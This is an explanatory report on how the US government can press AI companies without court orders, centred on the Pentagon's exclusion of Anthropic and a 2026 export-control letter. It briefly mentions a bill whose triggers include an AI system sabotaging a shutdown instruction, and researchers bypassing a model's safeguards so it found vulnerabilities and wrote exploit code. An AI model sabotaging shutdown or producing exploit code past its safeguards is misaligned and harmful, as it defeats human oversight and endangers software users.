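# Government leverage over AI companies outside the courts: contracts, export licences, clearances and other levers

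## How a government can press an AI company without a court order

The US government buys AI companies' software, licenses exports of their products and of the chips those products run on, decides which firms may hold classified information, helps pay for new semiconductor plants and reviews mergers. In each of these roles, officials can withhold benefits or impose restrictions without first winning a lawsuit. The companies with the most at stake are frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

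Suppose the government issued a "halt order" telling an AI company to stop a training run, the weeks or months of computation on a large chip cluster that produce a model. If the company refused, what could the government do before a judge ruled?

In an October interview, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and a vice chair of the White House's new AI task force, called export controls an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). He said the executive branch had many other tools, including enforcement by the Justice Department. However, his example concerned a model already on sale, and a training run is harder to target.

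### Losing a benefit and breaking a duty

A company has a legal duty when a statute, or an order made under one, requires it to act or forbids it from acting. If the company refuses to comply, the government can go to court. The court can then order the company to comply and punish continued refusal as contempt, so the company can no longer pay the fine and carry on.

No federal statute plainly creates such a duty for training runs. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a 2024 legal memo from the Institute for Law & AI, reviewed the laws that might support a full system for tracking and licensing frontier models and concluded that they could not. Mark and Scher (2025) likewise argue in *Governing AI R&D* that the authority has to come from Congress.

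The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill of July 2026, would let the Homeland Security secretary order a developer to restrict or shut down a system after a "covered incident", according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. Such incidents include an AI system sabotaging an instruction to shut down, or unintended AI conduct causing at least ten deaths. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) puts the fine for violating an emergency order at up to $20 million a day. The bill might not cover a training run, because it applies to companies that already offer the system to outside users and earn at least $500 million a year from the technology. A model still in training has no users and no revenue, so the bill would cover it only if "the technology" included the developer's earlier models.

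A government can also withdraw a benefit, such as a contract or a subsidy. The company loses money, but it has broken no law and is still allowed to train AI models.

An official can impose a burden on a company by executive act. The main example is an export-control order. Once the company receives one, exporting the named item without a licence is illegal, even though no judge has reviewed the matter. But the order restricts only exports. If the government issued it in response to a developer defying an order to halt training, the developer could comply fully by stopping its exports and still continue training.

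A lever is a benefit the government can withdraw, or a burden it can impose, by executive decision without first obtaining a court judgment. The term covers lost contracts and export orders, but not fines that only a court can enforce.

The company can challenge these measures in court, but it bears the losses while it waits. In Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over its exclusion as a supplier, Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic* dates the government's first move to 27 February 2026, the first court order suspending part of it to 26 March, and the judgment in that case to 27 August. Anthropic therefore waited 27 days for any relief and six months for a final ruling from the trial court. A win may also come too late to repair the damage, because the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for such suits, lets a court set aside an agency's action but not award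 damages for customers lost in the meantime.

The government can also use two statutes to do nearly the same thing. A different court upheld a parallel exclusion of Anthropic in September. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a client note from the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, remarks that the government "only had to win once".

### The levers

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is the Commerce Department office that runs export controls on civilian goods with military uses. It can write a rule for everybody, or it can use an is-informed letter to notify a single company that named exports now need a licence. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) describes these letters as an informal tool that BIS increasingly uses. The chipmaker Nvidia received one on 26 August 2022, covering certain chips bound for China and Russia. It took effect immediately,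 according to the Institute for Law & AI.

The Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, lets agencies place rated orders, which a company must accept and fill ahead of its other orders. A supply-chain risk designation lets an agency exclude a supplier's products from its own systems and from the work its contractors do for it. Companies that want classified work need a facility clearance, the government's finding that the company itself may hold classified information. Chipmakers may have a CHIPS award, a grant or loan under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 for making semiconductors in the United States.

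| Lever | Who holds it | What it takes away | How quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelling contracts | Any agency that buys from the company | Government revenue | Days to months |
| Supply-chain risk designation | The defence secretary and, under one statute, other agency heads | Sales to the agency, and use of the product in contractors' work for it | At once for new purchases if the official finds urgency; months to remove what is installed |
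| Is-informed letter | BIS | The freedom to export named items without a licence | On receipt |
| Holding back a chip export licence | BIS | Advanced chips for data centres abroad | For as long as the application waits |
| Rated order | Agencies with delegated powers under the Defense Production Act | The company's choice of which orders to fill first | Days to weeks |
| Suspending a facility clearance | The Defense Department's security agency, for most contractors | New classified work | On notice |
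| Withholding a CHIPS award | Commerce Department | Grants or loans for US chip plants | At the next payment |
| Investigation | Federal Trade Commission or Justice Department | Staff time, documents and investors' confidence | Weeks for the first demands, years for an outcome |
| Merger review | The same two agencies | Time to close a deal | An initial wait, usually 30 days |

The last two are weak levers in the strict sense. The agencies can open an investigation or delay a merger by prolonging the review on their own, but they generally need a ruling to stop a merger for good unless the company gives up.

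Agencies can also attach conditions to their contracts, such as requiring a contractor to follow certain safety practices when it trains a model. A company can avoid those conditions by giving up the money. In 2024 the Institute for Law & AI suggested forbidding contractors to deal with companies that do not comply, and thought the courts would probably allow it. The Pentagon has since tried something similar by directive, telling its contractors to stop doing business with Anthropic, but the trial judge permanently blocked it in August 2026. The institute's forecast now looks optimistic, though a clause written into procurement rules might fare better in court than a directive.

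### Five tests

Five tests make the levers comparable: speed, size of the loss, reach, reviewability and cost to the government itself.

Speed matters because a lever that starts to hurt only after a model is trained can punish the developer but cannot prevent the training. Export controls are the fastest lever. Michael told his interviewers that in June 2026 Anthropic was under them within two hours of refusing to pull back a model whose safeguards had failed. This is his own account, and a favourable one, but the speed is believable because an is-informed letter skips the public notice and comment that a new regulation normally requires. Removing installed software takes far longer. The Pentagon gave its own offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

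The value of a government contract can make a company's possible loss look larger or smaller than it is. Harris and Cho compare Anthropic's Pentagon contract, worth up to $200 million, with the $14 billion in annualised revenue that the company reported in February 2026, and the contract comes to under 2 percent of it. Anthropic had more to lose from other customers. Some defence contractors reportedly stopped using its models after the Pentagon acted, while others waited to see how the conflict would end. The value of government contracts alone therefore understates the possible loss, and nobody can know the full amount when the government acts.

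A lever's reach is whether it affects the training run or only sales. The Institute for Law & AI separates controls on hardware, on the creation of a model and on its spread, and most of the levers in the table act on hardware or spread. Chip licences, for example, act on hardware. BIS widened them in November 2026, and Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026), a law firm's note, warns that the timing of approvals can affect access to computing capacity and the loans behind a data centre. A slow approval could delay a future training run at a foreign site, but it would not affect a run already under way on a cluster in Texas.

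US law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export, known as a deemed export, so an export control on an unfinished model could bar some of the developer's own researchers from working on it. The Institute for Law & AI raises the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to order a developer to put other work ahead of a dangerous model. It calls such a use unprecedentedly aggressive, because agencies have used the Act's priority power to get things made, not to stop them.

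Critics and officials disagree most about whether courts can review this kind of pressure. A company can sometimes challenge it, as Anthropic did when it sued over its exclusion and won one of its two cases. Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* argues that a company has no way to turn to the courts, because the executive can penalise it without publishing its reasons or meeting any set threshold. That is closer to the truth for export controls, because Congress exempted decisions under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 from the Administrative Procedure Act's provisions on judicial review. A company challenging one of those decisions must find some other ground, most likely a constitutional one.

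A company may have free-speech grounds to challenge export limits on its models. Michael cited past limits on exporting encryption as a precedent, but courts in the 1990s struck down export rules against publishing encryption software as unconstitutional restraints on speech. Those rulings are less helpful to an AI company than they might seem, because a frontier model in training is unpublished proprietary software. The Institute for Law & AI concludes that the government can usually restrict such software without facing a viable free-speech objection.

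This pressure also hurts the government, which loses a supplier, sometimes one that its own staff rely on. By May 2026, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), the White House was edging towards welcoming Anthropic back after months of legal battles because its most advanced models were too powerful to ignore. A company that expects this kind of reversal has a reason to hold out. But officials who believe a model is dangerous may have no gentler option. Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that officials use blunt tools because there is no trusted process for evaluating models and there are no proportionate remedies when something is wrong.

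### The price of refusal

A simple model puts these considerations together. For each lever, let p be the chance that the government uses it, d the company's loss per day while it is in force, t the number of days until relief, and r the lasting loss that remains afterwards. The expected cost of defiance, C, is the sum over all levers:

C = Σ p × (d × t + r)

Let V be what the company gains by finishing the run instead of halting it. The company defies the order if V is greater than C.

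The tests affect different terms. Size determines d and r. Reviewability mainly affects t, because a quick injunction shortens the wait, and the government's own costs affect p. Speed determines how much of the loss the company suffers while it can still change its mind. Reach differs from the others because a lever that stops the computation removes the option of finishing the run, and therefore V, instead of adding to the company's losses if it finishes.

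In a hypothetical case with invented figures, a developer values finishing its training run at $3 billion and faces three government levers.

| Lever | p | d | t | r | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion from federal contracts | 0.9 | $1 million | 180 days | $100 million | $252 million |
| Export-control letter covering the models it already sells | 0.6 | $60 million | 20 days | $500 million | $1,020 million |
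| Investigation | 0.5 | $0.2 million | 500 days | $200 million | $150 million |

The total is $1,422 million, less than half of what the run is worth, so the developer keeps training. If the export controls last 90 days instead of 20, the export-control row rises to $3,540 million and the total to $3,942 million, and the developer stops. The decision changes at about 64 days. If the developer also believes the government is only half as likely to send the letter, p falls to 0.3, the total drops to $2,172 million, and the developer keeps training again. In this example, the decision depends on how long the export controls would last and whether the threat is credible, and the contracts hardly matter.

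A lever can also work without being used, if the threat to use it is credible. Two weeks after the June 2026 export controls, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, and said it did so at the government's request. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* attributes this to an implicit threat. That is an inference, since OpenAI may have had its own reasons to cooperate, but it is what we would expect if one visible use of a lever makes the threat more credible to every other company. Although the article is hostile to the administration, it concedes that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate.

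The model treats the levers as independent, but a customer frightened off by one cannot leave again because of another, and a government that has used one lever may be readier to use the next. The model also omits reputation, which defiance can improve. Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, became the most popular free app in Apple's US store the day after the Pentagon moved against the company. Researchers may quit if their company gives in, or if it refuses and they think the refusal reckless. Some companies will refuse on principle even when the formula favours complying, and others will obey an order because they think it is right, even though they could withstand the consequences of defying it.

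A developer can weigh a lost contract against the value of a model. Criminal liability is the hardest pressure to include in that calculation, because executives can go to prison for wilfully breaching export controls, and few of them would treat that risk as one more daily loss.

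## The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon began over two restrictions in a contract. Within months, the president had told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defence secretary had told military contractors to stop doing any business with the company. The fullest public record is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in which Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts.

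### The contract and the ultimatum

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other companies' platforms. The Pentagon's security agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

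The terms for Claude Gov were looser than those for ordinary customers. The Pentagon could use the model for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision. Anthropic could neither see what the Pentagon asked the model nor shut it off, so it had to rely on the contract to enforce these limits.

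In autumn 2025, during talks about adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, officials asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026, defence secretary Pete Hegseth required similar wording in all Pentagon AI contracts. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous killing.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the company's position in emails to Michael, who was negotiating for the Pentagon. He wrote that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. He also argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that lawmakers did not anticipate when they wrote the existing laws, so a promise to stay within the law would not have addressed his concern. He offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another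 supplier.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree.

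At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Donald Trump posted an order on Truth Social telling every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. He gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out, and threatened civil and criminal consequences if Anthropic was unhelpful during the transition. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted on X that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and that, effective immediately, no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

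The next business day, 2 March, Michael wrote a four-page memo justifying the designation, and Hegseth signed the formal determinations on 3 March. Hegseth used two statutes. Section 3252 (10 U.S.C. § 3252) is a defence procurement law that Congress passed because it feared foreign sabotage of military computer systems. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA) gives agency heads a similar power in 41 U.S.C. § 4713. Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

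### How the exclusion spread

Federal agencies were the first to act. Within hours of Trump's post, the General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on the AI service it runs for other agencies, and the government's personnel office blocked access to Claude. State Department staff were told to cancel everything with Anthropic and remove it as a subcontractor. The Treasury, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs departments followed the next week. The National Nuclear Security Administration told its teams to pause projects that used Anthropic's models.

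Companies that sell to the government reacted next. Some defence contractors dropped or reconsidered Claude, and the effect reached beyond defence: one partner with a multi-million-dollar Anthropic contract switched to a competing model to serve the Food and Drug Administration. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it, and several law firms issued alerts suggesting that defence contractors might be safest reconsidering the relationship.

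Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and reduce its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". The company had an obvious interest in a high estimate, but Lin noted that the government offered no evidence against it.

Much of this fear came from Hegseth's post, which went far beyond either statute. The two formal designations restrict what the Pentagon and its contractors may buy from Anthropic, but the ban Hegseth announced covered all trade with the company, including sales to it.

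| | Hegseth's announced ban | Section 3252 designation | FASCSA designation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to act | Every company that does business with the military | Suppliers to national security systems | Pentagon contractors and subcontractors on covered work |
| What they must give up | All commercial activity with Anthropic | Anthropic's products in those systems | Anthropic's products in performing the contract |
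| May a defence contractor use Claude for unrelated business? | No | Yes | Probably, depending on the use |
| May it sell computing to Anthropic? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Position in November 2026 | Permanently blocked | Set aside | In force |

The fourth row of the table matters most for a company that trains large models. Amazon and Google supply much of the computing power Anthropic uses to train and run Claude, and both also sell cloud services to the military. Under Hegseth's ban, each would have had to choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon. If both had chosen the Pentagon, Anthropic could have lost the chips it needed for a training run, even without an order to stop training.

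They might not have complied. Both companies had invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, and the Pentagon would have struggled to replace two of its main cloud suppliers. The ban also had no legal force. The government's lawyers conceded in court that Hegseth had no statutory basis for it, and argued that nobody should therefore take his words literally. But at Lin's first hearing, in March, they would not agree to an injunction against it. She pointed out that the Pentagon could enforce the ban quietly by denying future contracts to companies that ignored it. A supplier would have had trouble proving why it lost a bid.

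### What a contractor has to do

The FASCSA designation affects contractors mainly through two standard provisions of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for government purchasing. FAR 52.204-29 applies when a company bids, and FAR 52.204-30 applies while it performs the contract.

A company whose programmers use Claude might want to build logistics software for the Army. Before bidding, it must search the government's contractor database for FASCSA orders and make a "reasonable inquiry" into whether it would supply or use anything they prohibit. The inquiry must cover information the company already has, but does not require an outside auditor. By submitting the bid, the company represents that it will not supply or use a prohibited product. If it cannot make that representation, it must disclose the product and may ask for a waiver.

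After winning the contract, the company must check the database again at least every three months. If it finds a prohibited product in its work, it must tell the government within three business days. Within another ten business days, it must explain what it has done in response and how it will prevent a repeat. It must also put the same duties into its subcontracts, including those for ordinary commercial products, so a small software firm several subcontracts removed from the Army may have to search its own systems for Claude.

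The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says a contractor may have to stop using Anthropic's products if the Pentagon directs it to, but only in performing the government contract. Whether the rule covers general office work, such as using Claude to draft a staff newsletter, depends on the case. The exclusion can spread further than the law requires because many companies will not want to risk getting this wrong. A knowingly false representation to the government can lead to liability under the False Claims Act, which allows triple damages, and banning Claude throughout the company may be cheaper than tracking who uses it for what.

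The wording of the two FAR provisions arguably does not cover this designation. They were written for exclusion orders that follow an interagency council's recommendation under a different part of FASCSA, whereas Hegseth acted alone under § 4713. Few contractors are likely to risk a defence contract on that argument. National Law Review advises them to treat the designation as an active compliance requirement and expects contracting officers to cite it when they ask for certifications.

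### Retaliation against a contractor's speech

The government can usually choose its suppliers for almost any reason, but it generally cannot punish a supplier for criticising it. The Supreme Court applied that rule to contractors in *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), after a Kansas county ended its contract with a rubbish hauler who had publicly criticised its commissioners. A contractor must show that it spoke on a matter of public concern and that its speech was a substantial or motivating factor in the decision to drop it. The government still wins if it proves that it would have made the same decision anyway, or that its legitimate interests as a customer outweigh the contractor's interest in speaking.

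In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the gun-rights group alleged that New York's financial regulator had pushed insurers to drop it because of its advocacy. The Supreme Court held unanimously that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing speech the officials dislike. Hegseth's order to contractors resembles the regulator's alleged conduct, because he told private companies to cut off a business that had criticised him.

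Under both precedents, Anthropic's case depended on the government's motive. The company had refused the Pentagon's terms, which is a business decision, and had publicly explained why, which is protected speech. The courts had to decide whether the government was reacting to the refusal or to the criticism.

### Two statutes, two courts

Anthropic had to bring two cases because Congress requires challenges under FASCSA to go to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. A company has 60 days to petition that court after receiving notice of an exclusion (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Section 3252 doesn't require challenges to go there, so Anthropic challenged its designation under that section, along with the Trump and Hegseth posts, before Judge Lin in the federal trial court in San Francisco. It filed both cases on 9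 March.

| | Section 3252 | FASCSA |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal trial court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
| Who poses the risk, by statute | "An adversary" | Any person |
| Interim relief | Granted on 26 March | Refused on 8 April |
| Final ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the government, 2–1, 25 September |
| Did Anthropic's speech cause the designation? | Yes | No |
| Position in November 2026 | Permanent injunction in force | Rehearing petition pending |

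Lin's injunction of 26 March suspended the two posts and the Section 3252 designation. It did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or stop it from lawfully moving to another supplier. The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit but did not ask for an emergency stay. Both sides then agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

The D.C. Circuit saw the stakes differently, and on 8 April it declined to suspend the FASCSA designation while the case went on. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial management of how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war (the United States was then fighting Iran). But they sped up the case and heard argument on 19 May.

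The March and April rulings left Anthropic shut out of defence contracts but able to sell to other agencies. Contractors had to work out which ruling applied to which job. PBS's *Appeals court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle* quotes Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, complaining of "substantial business uncertainty".

#### Lin's ruling of 27 August

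Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic, relying largely on the officials' own words. Trump had called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company", and Hegseth had accused it of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". Michael's memo was more restrained, but he too wrote that the risk had grown because Anthropic was acting in "an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin also found it telling that the officials had announced the punishment on social media before starting the process that was supposed to justify it.

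The government answered that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin rejected this partly because the government's own lawyers had said the Pentagon feared that Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever the contract said. She reasoned that if this was the real fear, signing the contract would not have prevented the designation, so Anthropic's refusal to sign could not explain it.

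Lin also found that Anthropic did not fit Section 3252. Congress defined the risk as one that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system. Lin read this as aimed at covert acts, not at a supplier openly insisting on a contract term. Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude in the middle of a military operation. The undisputed evidence showed that it could not, because a deployed model does not change and Anthropic has no access to it. The Pentagon must test any new version before anyone there can use it.

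The process was faulty too. The Pentagon's rules require the under secretary for intelligence to write a risk assessment before a designation, but it was written by Michael, who was in charge of research and was also negotiating the contract. Hegseth had to consider less intrusive measures and explain to Congress why they would not work, but he only asserted that there were none. Lin held that Anthropic should also have had notice and a chance to respond. She relied on a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier that required such notice for Hesai, which the Pentagon had labelled a Chinese military company.

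Lin rejected Anthropic's separate claim that the president had no authority to tell agencies to stop using its products, because the company had not shown what limit on his power he had crossed. She also repeated that the Pentagon could choose any AI supplier it liked. An administration that simply stopped buying from a company, without insulting it or involving its other customers, would be much harder to beat in court.

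#### The D.C. Circuit's ruling of 25 September

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. They held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a national security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the government had by then abandoned its claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude Gov after deployment, but the majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory send the Pentagon an altered update. The majority also cited government tasks that the model had refused. In one 2025 incident that the government's lawyers often mentioned, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic fixed the problem when it found out.

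The majority did not require a finding of malice, because Congress worded FASCSA differently from Section 3252. FASCSA covers the risk that someone will sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, take data from it or "otherwise manipulate" it. Anthropic argued that "manipulate" must refer to something malicious, like the sabotage listed before it. The majority disagreed, reasoning that a supplier can manipulate a product for reasons it considers honourable and that, whatever the motive, the military may be unable to use the product when it needs to. FASCSA also does not require the person to be "an adversary", the word on which much of Lin's analysis depended.

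This reading is plausible but broad. Any software company can change its next version, so almost any of them could "manipulate" its product in this sense. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer ask whether a cloud provider would become a supply-chain risk by saying it will cut off service if the government does not pay. They ask the same about a logistics contractor that will not send staff into a war zone without protection, but that example is weaker because FASCSA applies to information technology and products that contain it.

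The majority agreed that Anthropic had engaged in protected speech and had suffered legally significant harm, but found "no causal connection" between its public statements and the designation. In their view, Hegseth acted because the negotiations had failed. They excused the lack of advance notice because of the urgency of the Iran war, which began within days of the dispute, and noted that Anthropic later had a chance to respond.

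Each court has some evidence for its view of the motive. Hegseth threatened the designation on 24 February, two days before Amodei's public refusal, and made it depend on the contract terms, which supports Katsas. But the threat followed weeks of press coverage and a New York Times interview with Amodei, and Michael's memo listed the company's publicity among the reasons for the designation. The FASCSA designation is also easier to explain as a purchasing decision than Hegseth's wider ban is, because a worry about the software in military systems gives no reason to stop defence contractors from selling Anthropic unrelated goods such as office furniture.

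Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the May hearing, she had criticised Hegseth's decision, while Katsas and Rao stressed how unpredictable AI models are, as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, her dissent depended on whether Anthropic met the Act's definition of a supply-chain risk. The Clearinghouse says she concluded that the company did, but this is almost certainly a mistake, since that conclusion would have been a reason to join the majority.

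#### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the panel had given the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that the decision conflicted with Lin's ruling and Supreme Court precedent, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November. It argued that the case raises no legal question of broad significance, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

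Full-court rehearings are rare, but Morse (2026) considers one likely in Anthropic's case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, he points to three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. The court had not decided whether to rehear the case when he wrote on 20 November. The FASCSA designation, in force since March, remains in effect in the meantime.

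### The Pentagon's reasons and its continued use of Claude

The Pentagon's best argument holds even if Anthropic is not hostile. A military that builds a tool into its operations needs to know that the tool will work and that commanders can use it without first consulting the company's terms. Michael told the court that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had proposed that the Pentagon call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the two restrictions. Anthropic may have meant this as a concession, but an officer would understandably not want to make that call during an attack.

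The Pentagon also worried about what Anthropic might refuse next. Sharon Swingle, the government's lawyer, told the D.C. Circuit that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Michael said an Anthropic executive had questioned, in a conversation with another contractor, the use of Claude in one military operation. Before the designation, Amodei assured the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use, and Michael identified nothing Anthropic had done to stop it.

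Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, Thayer (2026) makes a similar case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, and that courts should review national security claims. But he objects that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

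These are good reasons to choose a different supplier but weaker reasons for a supply-chain risk designation, since Anthropic had offered to help with the switch. The government replied that ordinary purchasing rules would not keep Claude out of its contractors' work. Lin answered that Michael's memo never mentioned this problem and that existing rules already restrict subcontracts with companies the government has barred. However, those rules exempt commercial off-the-shelf products, and Claude might qualify as one. The Pentagon's concern about subcontractors was therefore more reasonable than her ruling suggests, even if its officials thought of it late.

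The government's behaviour after the designation is harder to reconcile with its warnings. It still needed Claude, and required up to six more months of service from a company it had just described as a danger to American troops. The Pentagon used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed, according to CNBC reporting cited in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). In April, White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on Mythos, Anthropic's new model with strong cybersecurity skills. According to news reports from about the same time, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, was starting to use it.

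The two courts drew opposite conclusions from this. Lin thought no government would seek such work from a company it really suspected of sabotage. The D.C. Circuit majority considered the continuing cooperation limited and gave it little weight. An innocent explanation for the use of Claude in Iran is that the Pentagon could not safely remove software from its systems at the start of a war, but that does not explain the interest in Mythos, a new product.

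On 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Michael said on CNBC that its products were "definitely" still a supply-chain risk. He complained that the company's terms prohibited using its software for battlefield management and weapons development, which makes the restrictions sound much wider than the two in dispute. He may have been thinking of defence contractors that use the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which has stricter terms. Asked whether the Pentagon still used Claude at all, he said it did not use it for "war activities" or for the tasks that Anthropic refuses, which did not rule out other uses.

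### Speed, loss and reach

The exclusion took effect at different speeds. Agencies that only had to switch off access did so within hours, and customers began to worry within days. The Pentagon gave itself 180 days, although it had the most reason to hurry if it believed its own memo. Courts removed the measures that threatened Anthropic's wider business but left the one that keeps it out of defence work.

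Anthropic's actual loss is hard to estimate because Lin's injunction interrupted the measures after 27 days. The government cited the company's later growth as proof that it had suffered little harm. Lin replied that growth under an injunction is weak evidence of what would have happened without one. Investors do not seem to have considered the surviving designation crippling, since they valued Anthropic at almost $2 trillion when it went public. Its shares were falling towards the offer price on the morning Michael spoke, but they were already well below their first-day high before he went on television.

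Anthropic kept both restrictions despite the pressure, and nine months after the ultimatum Michael was still complaining about the company's terms. The measures that took effect did not restrict its chips, data centres or researchers. It announced Mythos on 7 April, less than six weeks after Hegseth's post. Only Hegseth's ban on commercial activity could have cut off the computing Anthropic needs for training, and Lin's detailed account of the damage includes no cloud supplier that stopped serving the company.

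## The export-control letter that took two Anthropic models offline

On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an is-informed letter imposing export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two models it had released three days earlier. Within hours, Anthropic switched off both models for all customers worldwide. The controls lasted 18 days, and no court ruled on them. When the letter arrived, Anthropic was still fighting its separate exclusion from Pentagon work in two courts.

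### From 12 to 30 June

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company released Fable 5 to the public with unusually strict classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block requests for potentially harmful cybersecurity work. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

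Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one. The government and Anthropic disagree about what happened after the government learned of the researchers' report. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, says officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model and the company refused. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) mentions no such request. It describes only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass and calls the episode a misunderstanding.

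The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. It required Anthropic to get a licence to send either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). Lutnick also threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reports that a customer's lawsuit later claimed Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply.

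The letter allowed Americans to keep using both models, but Anthropic shut them off for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. It left its older models running. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the letter also covered foreigners inside the United States. Many people also use Claude through other companies' software, which sends requests to the model automatically. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, warned that even this indirect use by a foreign employee could count as an export. For example, if a programmer on a work visa at an Ohio bank had used one of the models, Anthropic could have been in breach without either company noticing.

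The shutdown also affected allied governments. The UK's AI Security Institute lost access to models it was testing, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

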